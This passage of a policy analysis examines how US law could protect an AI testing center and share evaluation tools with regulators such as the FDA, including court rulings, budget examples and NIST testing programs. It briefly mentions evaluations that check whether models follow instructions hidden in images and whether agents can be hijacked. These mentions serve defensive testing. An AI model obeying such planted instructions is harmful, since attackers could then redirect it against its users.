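The information-sharing law lapsed anyway after Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee, blocked a simple renewal. He wanted limits on the government's cyber defense agency, which he accused of policing speech. The government then shut down for six weeks over an unrelated budget fight. The spending law that ended the shutdown on November 12, 2025, revived the information-sharing law only until January 30, 2026, and later extensions carried it to December 11, 2026.

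In a November 1 letter, 35 business associations asked Congress to keep a provision in the annual defense bill that would extend the law through 2035, MeriTalk (2026) reported. The House had passed it. In the Senate, a July vote to begin debate on the defense bill failed, 50 to 46, over military action against Iran and the bill's total cost. Few people oppose the law, but it has spent more than a year on short extensions because the bills that carry it keep running into other disputes.

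This sunset has prompted useful work, including a House provision that would add a definition of AI to the 2015 law and update the rules for sharing information. AI policy goes out of date quickly, so a fixed review date is appealing. But the review has depended on which spending or defense bill was moving through Congress.

The center could probably stay open after the five-year sunset in H.R. 9363 took effect, so the sunset would do more harm beforehand. Researchers deciding whether to leave a company for the government, and developers deciding whether to share an unreleased model, would have to guess whether the center's legal protections would still apply a year later. Congress could instead require a report and a committee hearing every five years, and let the center's legal basis continue unless members vote to end it.

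### Protecting the head of an agency

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, because her service did not fit his priorities. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this limit violates the Constitution.

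Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the president all executive power, so he must be free to dismiss those who exercise it for him. The majority considered the FTC's work plainly executive because the agency writes binding rules, punishes companies that break them and sues in federal court. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on when it designed dozens of independent commissions.

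On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court kept the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's distinct history. Roberts wrote both opinions (National Constitution Center, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should get an exception. An AI testing center could hardly claim an exception on the same historical grounds.

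An "inferior officer" is an official with limited authority who works under a superior, and Congress may let a department head appoint one. The Supreme Court has twice allowed Congress to limit the dismissal of certain inferior officers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The *Slaughter* majority did not decide whether those rulings still hold, or whether a president may directly remove an officer whom a department head appointed, and both questions matter for the center.

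Under H.R. 9363, the center's director would probably be an inferior officer. There is a fairly good argument for allowing the director some protection from removal, since the director would have no regulatory power and the Court accepted that an office Congress creates does not necessarily have executive power.

The argument against it is that Roberts's majority opinion puts every exercise of executive power under the president, with no obvious exemption for a small office. The Court's earlier exception covered inferior officers without policymaking or administrative authority, but a director who runs a center, hires staff and signs agreements has at least some administrative authority. A drafter would be unwise to count on such a clause surviving.

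It seems clearer that an agency's head gets harder to protect from dismissal as the agency's powers grow. The FRONTIER Act's under secretary would license auditors and enforce duties against companies, so a limit on dismissing that official would look much like the one the Court struck down. The same goes for the center in the Great American AI Act, which could revoke an auditor's license. Congress may have to choose between a testing body whose head has some job security and one that can give orders to developers, unless it assigns testing and giving orders to separate bodies, as the FRONTIER Act and H.R. 9363 would together do.

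Even a valid protection is slow to enforce. A district judge ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case and did not rule until 15 months after her dismissal. A director of the center who won reinstatement after that long would return to different models and probably a different staff.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can also require Senate confirmation for inferior officers, set procedures that an agency must follow before it acts, and set a quorum for a body run by a commission. Senate confirmation would make it harder to install a loyalist permanently, but the CFPB has had acting directors for most of this period, and Vought did most of his cutting as acting director. A commission might be better suited to licensing auditors than to running a cyberattack test that officials need within a week.

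### What a statute stops

The cases suggest the following limits on what an administration, or Congress, can do to an agency.

| Threat | Without a statute | With a statute | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure by the executive branch | An order is enough | Unlawful, if somebody sues | CFPB |
| New legal name | An order is enough | Takes an act of Congress | US Digital Service, NIST |
| Congress withholds money | Possible | Possible | Office of Technology Assessment |
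| Administration refuses money | Easier | Depends on the wording | CFPB |
| Expiry | No date to miss | Possible, if the law has a sunset | 2015 information-sharing law |
| Dismissal of the head | Possible | Usually possible | FTC, CFPB |
| Staff cuts | Possible | Possible until duties suffer | CFPB |
| Silence or inactivity | Possible | Mostly possible | CFPB |

Congress can limit staff cuts even at an agency inside a larger department. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, it barred the Department of Homeland Security from substantially reducing the functions of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the disaster-response agency, and left staffing decisions to FEMA. In late 2025, department officials directed FEMA's leaders to plan a 50% staff cut. Judge Susan Illston ruled in September 2026 that the plan was unlawful and wrote that the number appeared "as if pulled from thin air", according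 to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts was unlawful* (2026).

A similar clause could stop a Commerce Secretary from halving the US center or ordering its director to do so. It would suit the center better than a limit on dismissal because it does not restrict the president's power over officers. But Illston's ruling set no specific remedy, and it came after thousands of FEMA employees had already left. A secretary who can replace the director could also appoint one who would make the cuts without being ordered to. And while people notice when FEMA's disaster aid fails to arrive, a halved testing program could go unnoticed for a year.

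Agency inaction is the hardest problem for a statute to prevent. The Supreme Court has held since 1985 that courts should usually not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, which helps explain why the CFPB's bringing only one new case in a year was not itself grounds for a lawsuit. In 2004 the Court added that judges can compel an agency to act only when the law requires a specific action. A duty to publish a named report by a certain date is specific enough, while a duty to "evaluate" AI systems is probably too general. Members of the public also have a better chance of being allowed to sue for a report if they are entitled to read it.

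## Shared evaluation tools for sector regulators

The history of older agencies suggests that a statute protects an office better than it protects the office's work, unless people outside the office depend on that work enough to fight for it. Obernolte's plan would give the US center such users by having it make testing tools for sector regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices.

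### What the toolbox would contain

Obernolte told the January 2026 hearing that the center's evaluations would give regulators a toolbox "so everyone doesn't have to reinvent the wheel" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026). In an April 2025 speech, he said, "We can't expect all of our sectoral regulators to be experts on AI", and described a toolbox of testing methods, sandboxes (controlled settings for trying out risky systems) and pools of technical experts whom agencies could call on (Nextgov, *Obernolte calls on fellow lawmakers to tackle sector-specific AI regulation*, 2025).

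Like British ministers, Obernolte wants to leave the decisions to existing regulators because a model's risks depend on how it is used. MeriTalk reported his example of a model that is too risky for a pacemaker but fine for a video game. In *US Representative Obernolte calls for ‘hub and spoke’ AI legislation*, Whitford (2026) reports that Obernolte calls this approach "hub and spoke" and contrasts it with the European Union's centralized system.

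Kratsios agrees that sector regulators should be the spokes. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that he said the FDA should keep regulating AI medical diagnostics and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) should keep regulating drones. He and Obernolte differ over whether the hub should mainly write standards or evaluate models, but a regulator could use both standards and evaluations. The FDA already keeps a list of published standards that device makers can follow to show that part of a product is safe.

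### One medical tool, from shared test to FDA decision

Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that reads chest X-rays in the emergency department and moves those showing a likely collapsed lung to the top of the radiologist's list. The FDA has cleared tools for this task since 2019. The company's tool runs on a general-purpose model rented from a large AI developer.

The central body does the testing that isn't specific to medicine. It writes a test that checks whether an image-reading model gives the same answer when the picture is slightly darker or comes from a different machine, and whether the model follows instructions typed into a corner of the image. It tries the test on several models to see whether a high score is meaningful. It also holds back a set of images that no developer has seen, because a model trained on the test images can score well without being able to read new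 ones. It lends the FDA someone who has run such tests before.

The FDA then adds what it knows about emergency departments. A missed collapsed lung can kill a patient within hours, while a false alarm takes up a minute or two of a radiologist's time, so the FDA would accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. It would want X-rays from the portable machines that emergency staff use, with diagnoses that other scans have confirmed, and separate results for older and younger patients.

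The company includes the results in its application. For a moderate-risk device, this is usually a 510(k), in which the company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A shared test makes the comparison easier because both products can read the same hidden images.

The developer will probably replace the underlying model within months. The FDA can approve a plan for future changes, and the plan could require the developer to pass the test again before each update. If hospitals later reported missed cases, FDA inspectors could rerun the test on the version in use. A much lower score than the one in the application would support a recall.

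The FDA already does some of this without help. It has its own engineering laboratory and runs a program that reviews a measuring method once, then accepts it from any device maker that uses it as intended. So the FDA, though it is the agency in Obernolte's favorite example, is among the regulators that need the toolbox least, and a small regulator without an AI laboratory would gain more from it.

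### When sharing saves money

Let $B$ be what it costs a regulator to build its own test, $S$ the cost of one shared test, and $A$ what each regulator spends adapting the shared test to its field. Sharing among $n$ regulators is cheaper when

$$S + nA < nB, \qquad \text{that is, when } n > \frac{S}{B-A}.$$

The figures in the table are invented. A regulator's own test costs $3 million, while the shared test costs $5 million because it has to suit more kinds of product.

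| Regulators | Each builds its own | Shared, adaptation costs $1 million each | Shared, adaptation costs $2.5 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6 million | $7 million | $10 million |
| 3 | $9 million | $8 million | $12.5 million |
| 6 | $18 million | $11 million | $20 million |
| 12 | $36 million | $17 million | $35 million |

Sharing saves money once a third regulator joins if the tools are cheap to adapt, but it takes more than ten regulators if adaptation is expensive. So the case for the toolbox depends mostly on how much of the work is the same in every field. Testing for weaknesses to hidden instructions is probably much the same for a hospital and a bank, but collecting X-rays with confirmed diagnoses is useful only in medicine and may well be the most expensive part.

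The case for sharing is stronger over several years because a regulator's choice of patients and cutoffs may stay useful longer than the tests, which become less informative as models improve or developers train on similar tasks. If every regulator needs a new test each year for three years but the expensive adaptation only has to happen once, sharing costs $15 million plus $2.5 million per regulator, compared with $9 million per regulator for separate tests. Sharing is then again cheaper with three or more regulators.

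The savings would go to the regulators, though, while the center would pay for the shared test. At these prices, one test would use half of the center's $10 million yearly budget. Federal law lets agencies pay each other for services, so the regulators could split the bill, but each would have some reason to wait for the others to pay first.

Experts may be harder to get than money. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, pointed to a large gap between demand for people who can put responsible AI into practice and the number ready to do it. If six regulators each tried to hire a testing team, they would compete with one another and with AI companies.

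### NIST's new platform

The government's closest thing to the toolbox is the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which opened in July 2026. The US center is also part of NIST, but a different division, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, runs AITE. An outside organization can give AITE a task and a dataset that nobody else has. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them on the hidden data and publishes each model's scores by name, with a measure of uncertainty.

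A regulator could take part by providing data. The FDA, for instance, could supply X-rays with confirmed diagnoses and learn how the leading models read them without giving the images to any company. The first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

AITE is still very small. It began with three tests and results from a single model. NIST (2026) planned four phases, growing toward hundreds of tasks, but set no dates because the pace depends on capacity and on how many people take part. The full version would be secure enough for sensitive but unclassified government data.

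Two of NIST's testing rules would be awkward for a regulator. Participation is voluntary, so the developer of a weak model can decline to take part. NIST also tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, so results may come too late for a regulator with deadlines. The FDA, for example, aims to decide on a 510(k) application within 90 days of review time.

### Face recognition: a shared test that a regulator used

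NIST has tested face recognition software in one form or another since 2000. Companies submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on its own computers against photographs the companies never see. The tests are useful largely because they compare so many algorithms. In 2019 NIST examined nearly 200 and found that many falsely matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, which few buyers could have discovered themselves. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security have helped pay for the testing.

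The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the clearest example of a regulator using these tests, although it covers most of the economy rather than one sector. Websites for children under 13 need a parent's consent before collecting a child's data. In 2023 the games-rating board ESRB and the companies Yoti and SuperAwesome proposed to the FTC software that estimates from a photograph whether the person consenting is an adult. The proposal drew 354 comments, and critics worried about how the software would store faces and whether it would help people make deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *FTC rejects software companies’ bid to use facial recognition* (2024).

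Yoti had sent its model to NIST in September 2023, but NIST had not reported its results by the FTC's deadline of March 29, 2024. The applicants asked for 90 more days. The FTC denied their application instead, leaving them free to reapply, and wrote that it expected NIST's report to "materially assist" it and the public (FTC 2024). NIST published its results about two months later, within the extension the applicants had requested. It had tested six algorithms and found that none was clearly the best.

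The shared test would have been useful, but it was late. A regulator that must meet a legal deadline can't rely on a laboratory that isn't bound by one.

In a December 2024 enforcement case, the FTC accused IntelliVision, a maker of face recognition software, of claiming without evidence that its product was among the most accurate available and free of racial and gender bias. The complaint cited NIST's tests, in which IntelliVision's algorithms were not among the hundred best and made more errors with some groups than others. The toolbox worked here as Obernolte describes, with a technical body measuring the product and an agency with legal powers deciding what to do about it.

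### Inspect and the center's agreements

The UK institute released its testing software, Inspect, for free in May 2024. An Inspect test has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model attempts them, and a "scorer" that grades the answers. A regulator could adapt a test with little work by keeping the solver, putting in its own tasks and setting its own standard for a pass.

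Inspect's known users are mostly other evaluation bodies, AI companies and research groups. The US center used it in early 2025 to test whether attackers could hijack AI agents. No sector regulator is known to have based a decision on Inspect. Britain's medicines regulator set up its own program in 2024, the AI Airlock, to test AI medical devices with their makers. Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025) shows a petition to put teams from the institute inside the regulators. When the site counted, the petition had 15 of the 10,000 signatures needed for a government reply.

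The US center's agreements with other agencies have a similar gap. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to provide tools and advice on methods to the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government. The two planned to write guidelines and checklists that any agency could use to assess AI products for its own work. GSA said this would help agencies "avoid duplicating efforts", which is nearly the same argument Obernolte made. But GSA and the agencies it serves were choosing tools for their own staff. A task force from November 2024 included the defense, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health, but none of them joined to regulate a product.

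NIST has also made tools available to anyone. According to NIST, in 2024 it released Dioptra, free software that measures how much an attack degrades an AI system, and began ARIA, a program that studies how systems behave when people use them in realistic settings. The Young-Cantwell bill in the Senate would have science agencies publish curated datasets in fields such as medicine and transportation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. Those datasets could help companies build products, but a regulator could not use them as a hidden test because they would be public.

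### The bill's bar on regulatory use

Obernolte's own bill, H.R. 9363, gives the toolbox little support. The director would have to consult the White House science office, the intelligence agencies and the energy, defense and homeland security departments, and would choose which other agencies to add. The bill's list names no sector regulators. Most of the testing duties concern systems with implications for national or economic security, and the X-ray tool would probably not have such implications.

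Other shared tools are in separate bills that the committee approved at the same markup. One bill would have NIST write voluntary templates for documenting AI models. Another would create a national database of AI flaws, which a regulator could search before an inspection (the House Science Committee published summaries of both bills).

The confidentiality clause is a bigger problem. If a "covered entity", meaning a company or group able to develop or evaluate the most important AI systems, gives the center information, no federal, state, local or tribal government may use that information to regulate the entity's related activities. If a similar clause had covered NIST's face recognition tests, IntelliVision could have argued that the FTC had no right to cite results from software the company had submitted voluntarily.

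The clause has a good purpose, because developers let CAISI test unreleased models with weakened safeguards and might stop if the findings could appear in a lawsuit. Aviation has had a similar arrangement since 1976. Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The FAA learns about dangers from the reports but does not use them to punish pilots unless they concern a crime or an accident.

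The bar also leaves room for shared tools, because it covers only information. The center could give the FDA a test to run on a product that a company has submitted for approval, and the result would be the FDA's own. The clause would stop the kind of sharing seen in the IntelliVision case, in which the FTC cited NIST's own results.

It would also have some odd effects. In the X-ray example, the large AI developer is a covered entity, but the company that sells the tool to hospitals probably is not. The FDA could use the center's findings about the model when it reviews the smaller company's application, but not if the large developer sold the same tool itself. Under the House Science Committee text, a company may consent to publication of its information but not to its regulatory use, so a developer might not be able to rely on a good result from the center. It could presumably get around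 this by sending the FDA its own copy of the result.

The committee's substitute also dropped the June 16 draft's safeguard for existing duties to report to regulators. Without it, a company might claim that a document it had already given to the center was off limits to the FDA. The claim would be weak because the FDA could demand the document under its own powers, but it could cause delay.

Congress could fix most of this by adding a sentence or two to H.R. 9363. The 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information also bars regulatory use, but it lets agencies use the information to help shape cybersecurity rules. H.R. 9363 could include a similar exception, let the company consent to regulatory use, and restore the safeguard from the June 16 draft. Developers would lose little, because regulators still could not use a confidential test to punish the company that volunteered for it.

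### Secret tests and public decisions

Civil regulators could make little use of the classified benchmarks that the president's June order calls for. If the FDA refused to clear a device because of a classified test, the company could not see what it had failed, its experts could not check the test for mistakes, and a judge would have trouble reviewing the decision. Most FDA reviewers also lack security clearances.

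A few civil regulators are exceptions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission routinely handles classified information and might want to test whether a model could help someone attack a power plant. But it could more easily use the results of such a test to warn plant operators than to penalize an AI company.

Hidden test data is less of a problem than classification. NIST does not release its face photographs, but it publishes its methods, its scores and a good deal about the kinds of pictures it uses, all of which a company can dispute. The center's unclassified evaluations could work the same way. The risk is that the government's best testers will spend their time on classified work and civil regulators will get whatever is left.

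### Does a general test predict safety in a particular use?

A test score can mean very different things in two places even if the score itself is perfectly accurate. Suppose the X-ray tool detects 90% of collapsed lungs and correctly passes 90% of healthy patients. The chance that a flagged patient really has a collapsed lung is

$$\frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the share of patients who have one. Among emergency patients whom doctors already suspect of having it, $p$ might be 20%, and about 69% of the tool's alarms would be right. In routine screening with $p$ at 1%, only about 8% would be. These figures are invented, but the effect is real, and no amount of care by a central laboratory can remove it. Only someone who knows where hospitals will use the tool can say whether the score is good enough.

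Accuracy also depends on how and where a system is used. London's police commissioned Britain's National Physical Laboratory to test their live face recognition in the street, under their own operating conditions. The laboratory found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups at the setting the police used, but found one at lower settings. A ranking of algorithms on passport-style photographs would not have shown this.

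The toolbox's defenders can reply that regulators are supposed to add the context, and that a central body can teach them how. In August 2026 NIST released a draft guide for this purpose, the TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). It describes a four-stage method that organizations can use to design their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). If regulators use it, they will share a method rather than a test. That is safer but saves less money, since most of the work is then in adapting the method.

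The other worry is that one bad test would mislead every regulator that uses it. AI benchmarks contain plenty of errors. In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, and estimated that about 6.5% of its questions were faulty. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined.

When regulators share a test, its errors affect all of them at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that any test has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. If six regulators each build their own test independently, there is a 47% chance that at least one test is flawed, but only a one-in-a-million chance that all six are. If they share one test, there is a 10% chance that all six regulators are using a flawed test. The average number of regulators with a flawed test is the same in both cases, but with separate tests, a disagreement between regulators can reveal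 the mistake.

As a remedy, a government could use the savings to pay a second team to build an independent version of the shared test and compare the results. In the table, six regulators with low adaptation costs save $7 million by sharing, which is more than enough for this, though a government might not spend its savings this way.

### The clearinghouse proposal

In September 2026, policy researchers Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a different kind of hub in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*. Their federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, set minimum standards for them, collect fees from companies that opt in, and choose which auditor examines which developer. Companies now either test their own models or choose the firm that does.

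Garcia and Siegel Singh start from *Slaughter* and an earlier Supreme Court ruling, *Loper Bright*, which in 2024 ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws. They expect agencies to lose much of their neutrality and technical authority, and they hope private auditors under government supervision would be harder to pressure. An earlier plan, published in Tech Policy Press, would move assessment further from government by having a nonprofit run a fund for independent assessors.

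The proposal concerns the safety of AI models in general, but it could also help sector regulators. Several auditors would be less likely than one laboratory to repeat the same mistake. The prohibition in H.R. 9363 also covers only what companies give to the center's director, so a regulator could still use an accredited auditor's report.

Toys are the best of the memo's comparisons for this purpose. Since 2008, makers of children's products have had to have them tested by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts, so the commission decides whose tests count without running most of them itself. Cars are a worse comparison because American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and the government checks a sample afterwards.

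The opt-in fee is the plan's weak point. Toy testing works because companies can't legally sell toys without it, but a developer with something to hide could stay out of the clearinghouse. Even with accreditation, the FDA would still have to decide whether an auditor who knows language models can judge a medical device. Someone in government would also have to supervise the clearinghouse. The memo compares the clearinghouse to the board that oversees company auditors, but in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down part of the job protection for that board's members. A president who wanted to influence the assignment of auditors could try to do so through the clearinghouse's supervisors.

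### Would the users defend the center?

Regulators who relied on the center's tools would plausibly speak up for it under a hostile administration. This is an inference, because no sector regulator is yet known to rely on the center enough to test it.

Some evidence from elsewhere points that way. States that use the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaint data went to court to keep the bureau funded. Members of Congress also defend programs with customers in their districts. At the January 2026 hearing, Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, used much of her time to defend NIST's manufacturing centers, which the administration had tried to cut. Lima-Strong reports that she said Michigan's had created or saved 5,000 jobs in 2024.

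But the FDA, unlike the states and the Michigan manufacturers, is part of the federal executive branch. The president can fire its commissioner at will, and the commissioner cannot realistically sue the Commerce Secretary and would be taking a risk by complaining to Congress. CAISI's agreement with GSA was about three months old when White House officials stopped CAISI's publications in June 2026, and GSA is not known to have objected.

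Companies might be better allies for the center. If several regulators accepted the same test, a manufacturer could prepare for one test instead of four, which would give it a reason to keep the test going. But it could also press the center to keep the test easy. State regulators have no interest in an easy test and do not answer to the president, but H.R. 9363 would bar them, too, from using what developers share with the center.

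A more specific statutory duty might help more than either. Congress could require the center to give the FDA updated tests by a set date each year, which a court could enforce. A device maker waiting for the tests would also have a stronger claim than most people to the right to sue over a missed deadline.
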